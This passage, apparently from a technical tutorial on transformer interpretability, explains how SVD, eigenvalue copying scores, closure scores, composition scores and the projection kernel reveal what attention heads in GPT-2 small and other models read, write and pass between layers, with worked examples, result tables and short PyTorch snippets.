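The calculation searches for the best-aligned directions, so the baseline of $1/\sqrt d$ doesn't apply. *Principal angles between random subspaces and polynomials in two free projections* (Aubrun, 2021) derives the distribution of these angles for large random subspaces. If each subspace takes up a fraction $a$ of the dimensions, with $a$ at most one half, the largest cosine is about $2\sqrt{a(1-a)}$. That gives 0.55 for 64 dimensions out of 768 and 0.35 for 128 out of 4,096. A largest cosine of 0.5 in GPT-2 small is therefore no evidence that a head reads what it writes.

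The sum of the squared cosines is a more sensitive measure. It runs from 0 for perpendicular subspaces to 64 for identical ones. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) use it to compare different heads in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*. Their formula for random subspaces gives a mean of $64^2/768 = 5.33$ and a standard deviation of only 0.11. They advise caution with significance tests based on this formula, because even the real weights closest to random had a visibly different spread.

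None of these measures accounts for how strongly real inputs vary along each direction. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) warns that this omission can make comparisons between heads misleading.

### Eigenvalues and singular values

An eigenvector of a matrix is an input whose output lies along the same line, so $Mx = \lambda x$. The matrix from the worked example, with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), has eigenvalue 5 for the input (0, 1) and eigenvalue 3 for the input (1, −2). Its singular values are 6.71 and 2.24. Singular values measure how much the head writes, regardless of direction, while eigenvalues measure how much it writes along the line of the input.

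The angles connect the two. The sum of the eigenvalues equals the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries, called the trace, and

$$\sum_i \lambda_i = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(u_k \cdot v_k).$$

In the example both pair cosines are 0.894, so the right-hand side is 6 + 2 and the left-hand side is 5 + 3.

The sizes of the eigenvalues match the singular values only if the matrix is normal, meaning that $MM^\top = M^\top M$. The eigenvectors of a normal matrix can be chosen to be perpendicular, but those of the worked example are only about 27 degrees apart. A real matrix can also have complex eigenvalues, which come in pairs and mean that the matrix rotates some plane of inputs.

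The OV matrix $W_O W_V$ has the same non-zero eigenvalues as the 64 × 64 matrix $W_V W_O$. If $W_O W_V x = \lambda x$, multiplying both sides by $W_V$ gives $(W_V W_O)(W_V x) = \lambda\,(W_V x)$. Swapping the matrices does not generally preserve singular values. Elhage and colleagues had to correct a published diagram because a bug in their software made this swap when computing the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of squared singular values.

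### The copying test

Elhage and colleagues wanted an automatic way to detect heads that copy tokens. They looked at the full table from input tokens to output scores, $W_U W_O W_V W_E$, where $W_E$ is the embedding matrix. A positive eigenvalue of this table corresponds to a weighted set of tokens that raises its own scores. They summarised the eigenvalues as

$$\frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\sum_i |\lambda_i|},$$

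which is 1 if all the non-zero eigenvalues are positive and −1 if all of them are negative. The imaginary parts cancel in the numerator. A random matrix scores near zero.

The same swap reduces this enormous table to the 64 × 64 matrix $W_V W_E W_U W_O$. Leaving out the vocabulary gives $W_V W_O$, which tests whether the head copies directions in the residual stream:

```
eig = torch.linalg.eigvals(W_V @ W_O)
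score = (eig.sum() / eig.abs().sum()).real
```

For random factors with the same shape as GPT-2 small's, this second version should usually fall within 0.05 of zero. The two versions can give different results for the same head, for the reason head 10.7 illustrates.

In a one-layer model without MLPs, the test classed 10 of 12 heads as copying, which agreed with inspection of the tables. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) found second-layer OV matrices that resembled a negative identity matrix in a small model trained on number sequences, and the test classed those heads as negative copying. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) examined a model with two heads. One head copied, and half of the other head's eigenvalues were complex with negative real parts.

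*ReDeEP* (2024) replaces the test with an estimate based on the trace, because eigenvalues of such large matrices are slow to compute. The 64 × 64 version avoids most of that computation. The trace also does not reliably show how many eigenvalues are positive, since eigenvalues of 10, −1, −1 and −1 add up to 7 even though three of the four are negative.

### How a high copying score can mislead

Copying every token requires positive eigenvalues, but positive eigenvalues don't guarantee copying. Suppose a two-token model has the table

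$$\begin{bmatrix} -1 & -2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{bmatrix}.$$

Its eigenvalues are 1 and 2, so it gets a perfect copying score of 1. Yet attending to the first token lowers that token's score by 1 and raises the other token's by 3. Such cases can arise when the eigenvectors aren't perpendicular. Elhage and colleagues warned about them and described their test as detecting copying "on average".

The score can also fail to reflect most of what a head writes. The matrix with rows (1, 100) and (0, 1) has two eigenvalues of 1 and again scores 1. But its singular values are about 100 and 0.01. In the strongest pair, the read direction lies almost exactly along the second coordinate and the write direction almost exactly along the first, so almost all of the output is translation.

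One way to catch this is to divide the trace by the sum of the singular values instead of the sum of the eigenvalues' sizes. The result is the average of the pair cosines, weighted by singular value. It is 0.89 for the worked example and 0.02 for the matrix with the entry of 100, although both have a copying score of 1.

*Coinductive guide to inductive transformer heads* (2023) makes a related mistake by concluding that an OV matrix is symmetric because its eigenvalues are real and positive. The matrix in the worked example has eigenvalues of 5 and 3 but is not symmetric.

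Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, moved away from the eigenvalue test because it becomes much more complicated in large models with MLPs. They gave models repeated sequences of random tokens and counted a head as copying if its output raised the score of the token it attended to.

### Heads that nearly repeat themselves

Feng and Li asked what happens when a head's output passes through its own OV matrix $T$ a second time. For some heads the second pass changes little except the scale:

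$$T^2 \approx \alpha T.$$

A matrix $M$ is scaled idempotent if $M^2 = \alpha M$ for some scalar $\alpha$. A matrix with a single singular pair always meets this condition, because $(\sigma u v^\top)^2 = \sigma\,(v \cdot u)\,\sigma u v^\top$, so $\alpha$ is the singular value times the pair cosine. If the cosine is zero, the square is zero. With 64 pairs, the condition holds exactly only if each read direction is perpendicular to every write direction except its own partner, and $\sigma_k\,(u_k \cdot v_k) = \alpha$ for every pair, so pairs with larger singular values must have smaller cosines.

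If $W_V W_O$ is a non-zero multiple $\alpha$ of the identity matrix, all the non-zero eigenvalues of $W_O W_V$ equal $\alpha$, and the residual-stream version of the copying test gives exactly 1 or −1, depending on the sign of $\alpha$. But the head need not be a copying head, because the cosine between the read and write directions can be small in every singular-vector pair.

Feng and Li measure how nearly a head meets the condition with a closure score, the squared cosine between $T^2$ and $T$ when each matrix is treated as one long list of numbers:

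$$\mathcal P = \frac{\langle T^2, T\rangle^2}{\|T^2\|^2\,\|T\|^2}.$$

They call a head strong if its score is at least 0.9, which allows $T^2$ to differ from $\alpha T$ by up to 32 per cent of the size of $T^2$. The worked example just passes, with a score of 0.906 and a fitted $\alpha$ of 5.6. It maps the input (3, 1) to (9, 17) and then to (27, 121). Those two outputs point 15 degrees apart, so a strong head can still change direction noticeably on a second pass.

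The survey covered every head in six models:

| Model | Heads | Median score | Strong heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 1,024 | 0.49 | 72 (7.03%) |
| Qwen3-4B | 1,152 | 0.28 | 67 (5.82%) |
| Mistral-7B | 1,024 | 0.32 | 72 (7.03%) |
| OLMo-2-13B | 1,600 | 0.53 | 128 (8.00%) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 5,120 | 0.27 | 204 (3.98%) |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 6,016 | 0.28 | 338 (5.62%) |

As a control, Feng and Li paired each output matrix with the wrong value matrix from the same layer. The median scores fell to between 0.00005 and 0.00014, and no mismatched pair reached 0.75, so low rank can't explain the result. The medians for real heads are thousands of times higher than the control medians, so partial closure is common and the strong heads are the upper end of a continuous range.

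A head could also get a high score if $T^2$ were tiny but happened to have the right shape. To check for this, Feng and Li divided the size of $T^2$ by the size of $T$. The median ratio for strong heads ranged from 0.032 to 2.51 across the models, and the smallest ratio for any strong head was 0.014. All but one of the 881 strong heads had a higher ratio than the median head in the same model.

In the three largest models, 69 to 76 per cent of the strong heads have a negative $\alpha$. In the ideal case, every pair cosine of such a head is negative, so the head subtracts some of each pattern it reads. This would fit Elhage and colleagues' suggestion that some heads clear information. But a head can clear information only if it attends to the position that stores it, and Feng and Li surveyed OV matrices, not attention.

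### Separating orientation from spectrum and rank

Feng and Li then tested whether closure comes from the spectrum, the two subspaces, or the way the head connects them. They used bases for the read and write spaces that line up with the principal angles. With these bases as the columns of $B_r$ and $B_w$, the head's matrix is $T = B_w K B_r^\top$. Applying it twice puts the product $B_r^\top B_w$ in the middle:

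$$T^2 = B_w K\,\big(B_r^\top B_w\big)\,K B_r^\top .$$

This product is a diagonal matrix whose diagonal entries are the cosines of the principal angles. The small square matrix $K$ determines which read directions feed which write directions, and how strongly. Randomly shuffling the rows and columns of $K$ and flipping some signs changes only these connections, leaving the rank, the singular values, both subspaces and all the principal angles the same.

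In two dimensions, the identity matrix satisfies the condition exactly. A 90-degree rotation has the same singular values and the same read and write spaces, but applying it twice reverses the input, and its closure score is zero.

The experiment compared all 7,304 heads in nine models with eight randomly scrambled versions of each. Scrambling lowered the median score from 0.336 to 0.0001, and 98.64 per cent of trained heads scored higher than the median of their scrambled versions. None of the 58,432 scrambled versions reached 0.85, and the highest-scoring one came from a head with nearly rank one, where closure is almost automatic. Random rotations gave almost the same result as shuffles. A survey of spectra or principal angles would therefore not detect this property.

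Many more heads could become strong than do. Feng and Li held each head's singular values and principal angles fixed and searched for the arrangement that gave the highest score. In a sample chosen without regard to closure, the median best score was above 0.8 in all 268 layers. Yet 87.3 per cent of the sampled heads that could reach 0.9 had not done so in training. In OLMo-1B and Pythia-2.8B, the heads that later became strong started with no more potential than the others. It is not known why training pushes only some heads towards closure.

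### Heads that share a value matrix

In models with grouped-query attention, closure in one head has a consequence for the others in its group. Suppose heads $i$ and $j$ share $W_V$, and head $j$ satisfies the condition exactly, so that $W_V W_O^j = \alpha_j I$. Then

$$T_i T_j = W_O^i\,(W_V W_O^j)\,W_V = \alpha_j\, W_O^i W_V = \alpha_j T_i .$$

Passing an input through head $j$ and then head $i$ gives the same result as passing it through head $i$ alone, scaled by head $j$'s coefficient.

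Feng and Li tested this on 1,458 pairs of heads in seven models, using 406 strong heads as head $j$. The formula, with $\alpha_j$ taken from head $j$ alone, accounted for a median of 91 to 94 per cent of the squared size of the product, depending on the model. They also fitted the coefficient separately for each pair. It was typically 96 to 97 per cent of $\alpha_j$, but only 1 to 5 per cent for heads with different value matrices.

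The heads in a group can still write different things, because the condition fixes only the part of each output matrix that the shared value matrix can read, and fixes that part only up to scale. The rest is free to vary, and it made up 37 to 55 per cent of the squared size of a typical strong head. So even a head that nearly satisfies the condition may write a lot that it can't read.

### Closure on real text

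Feng and Li also tested whether closure holds for vectors produced by real text. They ran four models on short passages from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and passed each head's output back through its own OV matrix. For the top-scoring tenth of heads, the median squared cosine between the output and the result of this second pass was 0.84 to 0.89, compared with about 0.01 for low-scoring heads in the same layers.

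This second pass is only a diagnostic. In an ordinary transformer, a head's output never goes back through the same head at the same layer, and heads that share a value matrix run in parallel. Feng and Li say their results don't establish that a model's predictions depend on closure. The scrambling experiment measured how the matrices changed but didn't test how using the scrambled heads would affect the models' predictions.

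## Tracing signals from one layer's heads to another's

Every later layer can read what a head writes. The simplest case has two heads that attend only to the current position. Let $W_1$ be the OV matrix of a head in an early layer and $W_2$ that of a head in a later one. The first head turns $x$ into $x + W_1 x$, and the second adds $W_2$ times that result. Leaving out normalisation, the two together apply

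$$(I + W_2)(I + W_1) = I + W_1 + W_2 + W_2 W_1 .$$

The identity matrix $I$ is the residual path, which carries the original vector past both heads unchanged. $W_1$ and $W_2$ give what each head writes in response to that vector. Only $W_2 W_1$ describes a signal that passes through both heads.

Multiplying the layers' singular values is the wrong way to estimate how a signal changes across layers. In GPT-2 small, each head reads from 64 dimensions, so at least 640 of the 768 input dimensions pass both heads unchanged, regardless of the heads' singular values.

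Even for the term $W_2 W_1$, multiplying the two heads' singular values doesn't generally give the singular values of the product, which also depend on how the heads' directions align. Suppose each head has just one singular pair, with a singular value of 5. The product's singular value is 25 if the second head's read direction is the same as the first head's write direction, zero if the two are perpendicular, and about 0.9 at the chance-level cosine of 0.036.

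When the heads attend to other positions, the route through both of them becomes

$$W_2 W_1 \sum_j \Big(\sum_k A^{(2)}_{ik} A^{(1)}_{kj}\Big) x_j ,$$

where $A^{(1)}$ and $A^{(2)}$ hold the two heads' attention weights. The pair acts like one head with its own attention weights and its own OV matrix, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual attention head. They found that virtual heads tend not to matter much in small two-layer models.

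Larger models have far more routes. In each of GPT-2 small's twelve layers, a signal can skip the attention block or go through one of twelve heads, which makes $13^{12}$ routes, or about 23 trillion, even without counting routes through the MLPs. Of these, 9,504 go through exactly two heads. Researchers need a way to find the few routes that matter that takes little compute.

### Value, query and key composition

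The expansion above treats attention weights as fixed. But an early head can also change where a later head attends, because the later head computes its attention scores from the same residual stream. Elhage and colleagues distinguish three ways in which an early head with matrix $W_{OV}$ can affect a later head, whose matrices carry a prime here:

| Type | What the early head changes | Matrix product |
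|---|---|---|
| Value composition | what the later head moves | $W'_{OV} W_{OV}$ |
| Query composition | what the later head looks for from the current position | $W'^{\top}_{QK} W_{OV}$ |
| Key composition | which positions match what the later head is looking for | $W'_{QK} W_{OV}$ |

Induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, are the standard example of key composition. Suppose a text contains "A B" and later "A" again. When the model processes B, a previous-token head attends to the A before it and records at B's position that the preceding token was A. At the second A, the induction head uses this record to attend to B and copy it. In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues analyzed, the only significant composition they found was key composition with a single first-layer head, and most heads were not involved in any.

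### The composition score and why it hides narrow channels

To measure how strongly two heads are connected, Elhage and colleagues divide the size of the relevant product by the sizes of its factors. For an early matrix $W$ and a later matrix $W'$, the composition score is

$$\mathrm{CS}(W', W) = \frac{\|W' W\|_F}{\|W'\|_F\, \|W\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the Frobenius norm. The score runs from 0 to 1. For query composition, $W'$ is the transposed QK matrix.

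The SVD shows what goes into the score. Let the early head have singular values $\sigma_j$ and write directions $u_j$, and let the later matrix have singular values $\tau_i$ and read directions $q_i$. Yamagiwa and colleagues work out the square of the score as

$$\mathrm{CS}^2 = \sum_{i,j} \frac{\tau_i^2\, \sigma_j^2}{\big(\sum_k \tau_k^2\big)\big(\sum_k \sigma_k^2\big)}\, (q_i \cdot u_j)^2 .$$

The weights add up to one, so the squared score is a weighted average of 4,096 squared cosines, one for each combination of a write direction and a read direction. If the directions are random, each squared cosine averages 1/768. The score is then about $1/\sqrt{768} = 0.0361$, regardless of the two spectra.

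Averaging over so many combinations hides a narrow connection. Suppose all 64 singular values are equal on each side and every cosine is at chance level except one, which is 0.5. That cosine is about fourteen standard deviations above chance, but it raises the squared score only from 0.001302 to 0.001363, and the score from 0.0361 to 0.0369. By the formula for random subspaces, about 100 of the 9,504 pairs of heads in GPT-2 small would score that high by chance.

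Breaking both matrices into rank-one parts solves this. For an early part $\sigma u v^\top$ and a later part $\tau p q^\top$,

$$\tau p q^\top\, \sigma u v^\top = \sigma\tau\,(q \cdot u)\, p v^\top .$$

The Frobenius norm of the result is $\sigma\tau\,|q \cdot u|$. Dividing by $\sigma$ and $\tau$ leaves the score $|q \cdot u|$, the absolute cosine between a write direction and a read direction, which is 0.5 in the example. Because the singular values cancel, a strong match between two very weak directions gets the same score as an equally close match between two strong ones, so it helps to list $\sigma$ and $\tau$ next to the cosine.

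An analyst can also split only the early head and score each part against the whole later matrix. In the example, the part with the strong connection then scores 0.072, twice the chance level.

With `write` and the early head's singular values `S1` from the earlier code, and the later head's query and key matrices as 64 × 768 arrays, all three versions take a few lines:

```
Q_Q, R_Q = torch.linalg.qr(W_Q.double().T)
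Q_K, R_K = torch.linalg.qr(W_K.double().T)
U, S2, Vh = torch.linalg.svd(R_Q @ R_K.T)
query_read = Q_Q @ U          # use Q_K @ Vh.T for keys
cos = write.T @ query_read    # part against part
part = (cos * S2).norm(dim=1) / S2.norm()
whole = (S1[:, None] * cos * S2).norm() / (S1.norm() * S2.norm())
```

The later head's normalisation gain has to be folded into its query and key matrices, as it was into the value matrix. Yamagiwa and colleagues found that preparing the matrices with TransformerLens's standard processing changes composition scores substantially.

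### The indirect-object task

Researchers can test such scores only on connections they already know about, and the best-known ones in GPT-2 small come from the indirect-object task. The model reads a text such as "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Kevin Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to a circuit, a set of components that together carry out a task. According to *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026), the circuit has 26 heads.

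1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads such as 3.0 attend to the first "John" and write a signal that the name is a repeat.
2. Inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) read this signal through their value matrices and move it to the last position. This is value composition.
3. Mover heads such as 9.9 read the inhibition heads' output through their queries. They attend less to "John" and more to "Mary", and copy the name they attend to. This is query composition.

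The wider circuit also includes previous-token and induction heads, which supply an example of key composition.

Merullo and colleagues used the circuit to test whether these links could be found from the weights alone. Their first attempt, which used whole matrices, failed because heads known to interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs.

### One strong component per inhibition head

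Merullo and colleagues split the inhibition heads into rank-one components and found that one component stood out in each head. For example, component 8.6.2 scored five standard deviations above the average component of head 8.6 for its connection to the queries of head 9.9. In duplicate-token head 3.0, two components, 3.0.1 and 3.0.2, stood out for their connection to the inhibition heads' values. On long sequences of random tokens with duplicates inserted, these two components separated the duplicates from the other tokens quite well.

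To test whether the model uses these components, the researchers set one component's singular value to zero, rebuilt the value and output matrices, and ran the model. They measured the effect with an inhibition score, which is head 9.9's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the first mention of the repeated name. Removing the component with the highest composition score generally lowered the inhibition score by 7 to 14 per cent, except in head 7.3, where it had little effect.

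The modest effect of removing one component is expected, since four heads send similar signals. A harsher test kept only one component in each inhibition head and removed the other 63. Keeping the component with the highest composition score lowered the average inhibition score from 0.7 to 0.3, while keeping the one with the largest singular value lowered it to 0.04. An analyst who examined only the components with the largest singular values would therefore have missed the connection.

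The components' outputs are also simple enough to control. In 200 prompts, half with the repeated name first and half with it second, Merullo and colleagues replaced an inhibition head's whole output with a chosen multiple of one write direction. Scaling component 8.10.1 in one direction made head 9.9 attend less to the name in first position, and scaling it in the other direction did the same for the name in second position, whatever the names were. Because the replacement removed the inhibition head's own attention, the effect couldn't have come from information that head took from the prompt. Random heads and other components did not have this effect.

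The same pattern appeared in Pythia-160M. Experiments that swapped activations between prompts identified an inhibition head, 6.6, that affects a mover head, 9.5. A single component, 6.6.2, dominated the signal, and an induction head, 4.11, had a strong value-composition score with this component. Pythia's developers released checkpoints from training, and adding the fully trained component to earlier checkpoints strengthened the inhibition, while subtracting the component weakened it.

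This is good evidence for narrow channels, but it comes from a few connections in two small models. The researchers also acknowledge relying heavily on what was already known about GPT-2 small.

### A pointer to items in a list

On ordinary web text, the inhibition heads are most active in lists such as "serotonin, dopamine, and …", where they attend to the items already named. Merullo and colleagues therefore designed a task with longer lists. Each prompt lists 3 to 20 objects to buy, then repeats all but one in a different order, and the model has to supply the missing object. They used 250 prompts for each list length. GPT-2 small does worse on longer lists, and it tends to choose the last object whether or not that is correct.

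Scaling one inhibition component can direct head 9.9 only to the first or last object. The researchers therefore varied three components together, each from −100 to 100 in steps of 10, giving 9,261 combinations. They list the components as 7.9.6, 8.6.2 and 8.6.10, though the last may be a slip for 8.10.1. For each combination, they recorded which object head 9.9 attended to most.

The space was divided into wedges, one for each position in the list. Each additional object added a wedge and narrowed the others, and at around nine or ten objects the wedges began to break up. This suggests that GPT-2 small performs poorly on long lists partly because it has to fit all the positions into a small space.

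When the researchers set the three components to a suitable point for the correct answer's position, accuracy with three objects rose from 64 to 86 per cent. With eight objects it reached about 51 per cent, roughly the unmodified model's accuracy with four. The intervention requires knowing where the answer is, so it isn't a way to make the model better at the task. The results show that the space can direct the mover head to most positions in a short list, and that the unmodified model often doesn't set the components to the right point.

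Larger models also get worse on longer lists, though more slowly. Pythia-6.9B does well up to about ten objects. It is not known whether larger models use the same mechanism with more capacity or a different mechanism.

### The subspace illusion

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) raised a general objection to experiments that change activations along a chosen direction. Such a change can affect the output by a route the model doesn't normally use.

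Suppose the first coordinate of a vector is 1 when John is named first and −1 when Mary is, but no later component reads this coordinate. The second coordinate is always zero, but a later head would respond if it changed. An experimenter takes the vector $(1, 0)$ from one prompt and replaces its component along the direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt2$ with that of $(-1, 0)$ from another. The result is $(0, -1)$. The later head responds to the new second coordinate, so the direction appears to be where the model tracks name order, even though the model never used it for that purpose.

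Merullo and colleagues responded by exchanging the inhibition components between pairs of prompts that differed only minimally, and comparing the effect with figures from Makelov and colleagues:

| What the experiment exchanged | Reduction in the score gap between the two names | Prompts in which the prediction switched |
|---|---|---|
| Inhibition components | 97.5% | 35% |
| Makelov and colleagues' baseline | −8% | 0.0% |
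| A single vector optimised for the task | 111.5% | 45.1% |

A reduction of 100 per cent means that the model no longer favours either name on average. The inhibition components come close to this without any optimisation on the task. However, the prediction did not switch to the other name in about two-thirds of prompts.

A large effect doesn't prove that a direction is genuine, since an illusory direction can have a large effect too. The directions' origin in the SVD is stronger evidence, because the inhibition head writes along them, and exchanging one component replaces a single term in the head's output with that term's value on another prompt.

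An illusion is still possible. A head could write $(1, 0)$ through two singular pairs, with write directions $(1, 1)/\sqrt2$ and $(1, -1)/\sqrt2$, whose second coordinates cancel. Exchanging only one of the pairs would end the cancellation and trigger the later head. But both components would then have an absolute cosine of 0.71 with the direction the later head reads, whereas only one component per inhibition head stood out in GPT-2 small. This makes cancellation within a head less likely, though the outputs of different heads could still cancel.

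### The missing channel for keys

For key composition, Merullo and colleagues examined the link between previous-token head 4.11 and induction head 5.5, both part of the indirect-object circuit. They found that none of the components of head 4.11 had an unusually high score.

The heads may still be connected despite this null result. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), which included models from the Pythia family, compared heads that show the attention pattern of an induction head with other heads in the same layers. Heads with the induction pattern had stronger key composition with earlier previous-token heads, and the difference was statistically significant in every comparison (p ≤ 0.0083).

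The findings are compatible if a previous-token head spreads its signal over many directions, each of which adds a little to the overall score without being an outlier. It probably needs many directions, because it has to pass on which of some 50,000 tokens came before. An inhibition head only has to indicate which of two names to avoid, and one number is enough for that.

### Comparing whole subspaces with the projection kernel

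A measure of the overlap between whole subspaces should be better at detecting wide channels. The sum of squared cosines that Yamagiwa and colleagues use for this is known as the projection kernel:

$$\mathrm{PK} = \sum_{i,j} (q_i \cdot u_j)^2 .$$

Here the $u_j$ span the space that an early head writes to, and the $q_i$ span the space that a later head's query, key or value matrix reads from. PK is the same sum as in the squared composition score, but with equal weights. If all the singular values in each matrix are equal, $\mathrm{PK} = 64^2 \times \mathrm{CS}^2$.

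The projection kernel weights all terms equally, so it depends only on which spaces the matrices use, not on their sizes. This avoids two problems with the composition score. In most of the highest-scoring pairs in GPT-2 small, the largest 10 to 100 of the 4,096 terms make up most of the total, so the score mainly reflects a few strong directions. Scores for value composition also tend to be lower for heads with large matrices, with a rank correlation of −0.39.

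The two measures mostly rank the 9,504 pairs of heads similarly, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.89. But among the pairs that matter most, those in the top 3 per cent by either measure, the correlations fall to between −0.25 and 0.19.

To see which measure is more useful, Yamagiwa and colleagues ranked all the pairs and checked how early 36 heads with known roles appeared. They scored the ranking by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking. A random ranking should score around 0.25, because the 36 heads are a quarter of all 144. Linear CKA and Procrustes similarity are general measures of how alike two matrices are.

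| Measure | Queries | Keys | Values | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection kernel | 0.446 | 0.451 | 0.289 | 0.395 |
| Composition score | 0.227 | 0.352 | 0.215 | 0.265 |
| Linear CKA | 0.337 | 0.323 | 0.409 | 0.356 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.328 | 0.269 | 0.428 | 0.342 |

On average, the whole-matrix composition score is barely better than chance, which fits what Merullo and colleagues found. The projection kernel is clearly better for queries and keys but not for values. It also had the highest averages in two other small models, with 0.268 in BLOOM-560M (compared with 0.141 for the composition score) and 0.251 in Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct (compared with 0.190).

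The test has weaknesses. Twelve of the 36 heads were not in the original circuit annotations and qualified because of their attention patterns on repeated random tokens. The test also counts a high score between two unlabelled heads as an error, although the connection may be real and serve another task.

The connections the projection kernel picks out include one from inhibition head 8.10 to the queries of mover head 9.6, and several from previous-token heads 4.11 and 5.6 to the keys of induction heads. The kernel therefore detects the key composition that the rank-one method missed. But its 20 strongest value connections don't include the one from duplicate-token head 3.0 to the inhibition heads, which Merullo and colleagues found in two components.

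In the example with one cosine of 0.5, the projection kernel rises only from 5.33 to 5.58. The kernel weights all directions equally, so it is sensitive to broad overlap but barely responds to a channel one or two dimensions wide. An analyst who doesn't know the channel's width needs both methods.

### Head 4.7 as a hub

Yamagiwa and colleagues also drew the strongest connections as a network, and head 4.7 in GPT-2 small had unusually many. When they counted how often each head was the best match for others, head 4.7 ranked first both for receiving from earlier heads through its values and for sending to the keys of later heads.

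The researchers guessed that such a head might attend to its own position and pass on the information there. To check, they measured each head's average attention to the current token on repeated sequences of random tokens. They classify head 4.7 as an identity head, meaning one that attends mostly to the current token, but it scored only 0.358, so most of its attention on these sequences went to other positions. Head 0.3 had the highest score, 0.966, and five heads in the first two layers scored above head 4.7.

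It is also unclear what purpose such a relay would serve, since later heads can already read earlier heads' outputs directly from the residual stream. Head 4.7 might move information into directions that later heads read more easily, or it might partly erase what it reads. The projection kernel can't distinguish these cases because it squares the cosines, which removes their signs. Yamagiwa and colleagues leave the question open.

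### Finding circuits from weights alone

Merullo and colleagues also tried to recover the indirect-object circuit without running the model. They started from inhibition component 7.9.6 and calculated its composition scores with earlier and later heads. Members of the known circuit stood out more clearly than when the scores were calculated with whole matrices. But the researchers judged this by eye and needed a known component to start from.

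They then looked for unknown connections by scoring every component in earlier layers against the queries of mover head 9.9. Four high-scoring components, 6.1.1, 6.2.5, 6.7.3 and 8.3.0, came from heads that earlier work had not linked to copying. Component 8.3.0 had the highest score of all, above every inhibition head.

Finding out what head 8.3 does required running the model. Removing component 8.3.0 changed the inhibition score on the indirect-object task by less than 0.01, so the head does not seem to act as an inhibition head there. It isn't a mover head either, since it never copied the token it attended to, while head 9.9 always did.

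On web text, head 8.3 often attended to words that could plausibly come next, so the researchers tested it on 84 pairs of verbs and nouns, in texts such as "I saw the book. I am reading the". Head 8.3 gave about 35 per cent of its attention to the noun if it suited the verb and about 5 per cent if it didn't. Adding a large multiple of the component's write direction to the residual stream raised head 9.9's attention to the same words from 9 to 12 per cent on average, but the effect varied between examples.

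Weight-only analysis can thus help researchers find connections to investigate, but it hasn't yet revealed what an unknown connection does. Component 8.3.0 also shows that a high composition score doesn't predict a large effect on a given task. The score measures whether a later head could read a signal, not how often the earlier head sends one.

*Every Component Is a Lookup* instead traces connections on actual prompts, separately for queries, keys and values. It ranks only heads above layer 0, and suggests that layer-0 components act like a constant contribution to every prompt. Such contributions can't be distinguished from task-specific ones using the weights alone. Ahmad and colleagues also use the model's behaviour on this task to learn masks that select singular directions.

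### What rotary position encoding blocks

GPT-2 uses the same QK matrix for every pair of positions. With rotary position encoding, the attention score between positions $i$ and $j$ becomes

$$x_i^\top W_Q^\top R_{i-j}\, W_K\, x_j ,$$

where $R_{i-j}$ is a rotation that depends on the distance between them. Merullo and colleagues say that non-linearities between queries and keys prevented them from calculating query and key composition scores in such models. The rotation is in fact linear at any fixed distance. The obstacle is that every distance has its own QK matrix, with its own singular values and directions.

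In a head with two internal dimensions, the top query direction can depend on the distance between tokens. Let $W_Q$ and $W_K$ both be $\mathrm{diag}(2, 1)$. At distance zero, the QK matrix is $\mathrm{diag}(4, 1)$, so the query responds most strongly to the first coordinate. At a distance where the rotation is 90 degrees, both singular values are 2, so no direction is strongest. A score for the top query direction is therefore meaningless without a specified distance.

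Rotary encoding leaves values alone, so Merullo and colleagues could still calculate the value-composition score between heads 4.11 and 6.6 in Pythia-160M.

The rotation of queries and keys happens inside the head's internal space, so it doesn't change which subspace of the residual stream the query and key matrices can read. The projection kernel therefore has the same value at every distance between tokens. But it doesn't provide the ranking of directions within that subspace that the rank-one method needs to find a narrow channel.

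Merullo and colleagues suggested using the query or key matrix alone, but did not try it. Yamagiwa and colleagues tested a score of this kind on Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, which uses rotary encoding. The score did slightly better than the projection kernel for keys (0.379 against 0.369) but much worse for queries (0.152 against 0.247). Such a score also depends on the heads' arbitrary internal coordinates. One could also calculate the rank-one scores separately at several distances and look for components that stand out over the whole range at which the later head attends.

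## What the weights alone cannot show

The weights of an attention head determine what it would write for any input, but not which inputs reach it or what later layers do with its output. The SVD also has limits. Most of the resulting errors leave some trace that an analyst can look for.

### Uneven inputs

A singular value measures how strongly a head scales a read direction, but the output also depends on how much of that direction the inputs contain. The squared singular values in the worked example are 45 and 5. If the inputs have a variance of 0.01 along the top read direction and 1 along the other, the output variances are 0.45 and 5, so the direction with the smaller singular value contributes about eleven times as much output variance.

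Inputs can also be correlated. If every input is a multiple of (3, 1), every output is a multiple of (9, 17), which is 9.5 degrees from the top write direction. The head then writes in only one direction, which is neither of the two output directions in the SVD.

Ranking singular pairs without data on the model's inputs can make a large difference in real models. *SVD-Attention* (Sanyal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ranked the singular pairs of QK matrices in two ways and removed the lowest-ranked pairs. One ranking used only singular values, and the other also used how much real token vectors vary along each direction. In layers 4 to 7 of RoBERTa-base, a text model similar to BERT, removing pairs lowered the F1 score on a question-answering test from 70.8 to 59.8 with the data-aware ranking. The score fell to 20.7 with singular values alone, even though that ranking kept about ten more pairs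 per head. In an image model, the two rankings differed by less than one percentage point of accuracy.

If all tokens have the same component along a key direction, it adds the same amount to all of a query's attention scores, and the softmax cancels it. No softmax follows the OV matrix, so a constant component along one of its read directions makes the head write a constant vector, like a bias. An analyst therefore needs both the mean and the variance of the input along each read direction.

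The weights can show that a read direction gets little input, whatever its singular value, if it is almost perpendicular to the embeddings and to everything earlier blocks can write. Overlap with an earlier write direction is much weaker evidence that a read direction gets substantial input, because the earlier component may rarely write along it. Recording real inputs shows how much input the direction gets.

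### Attention as a gate

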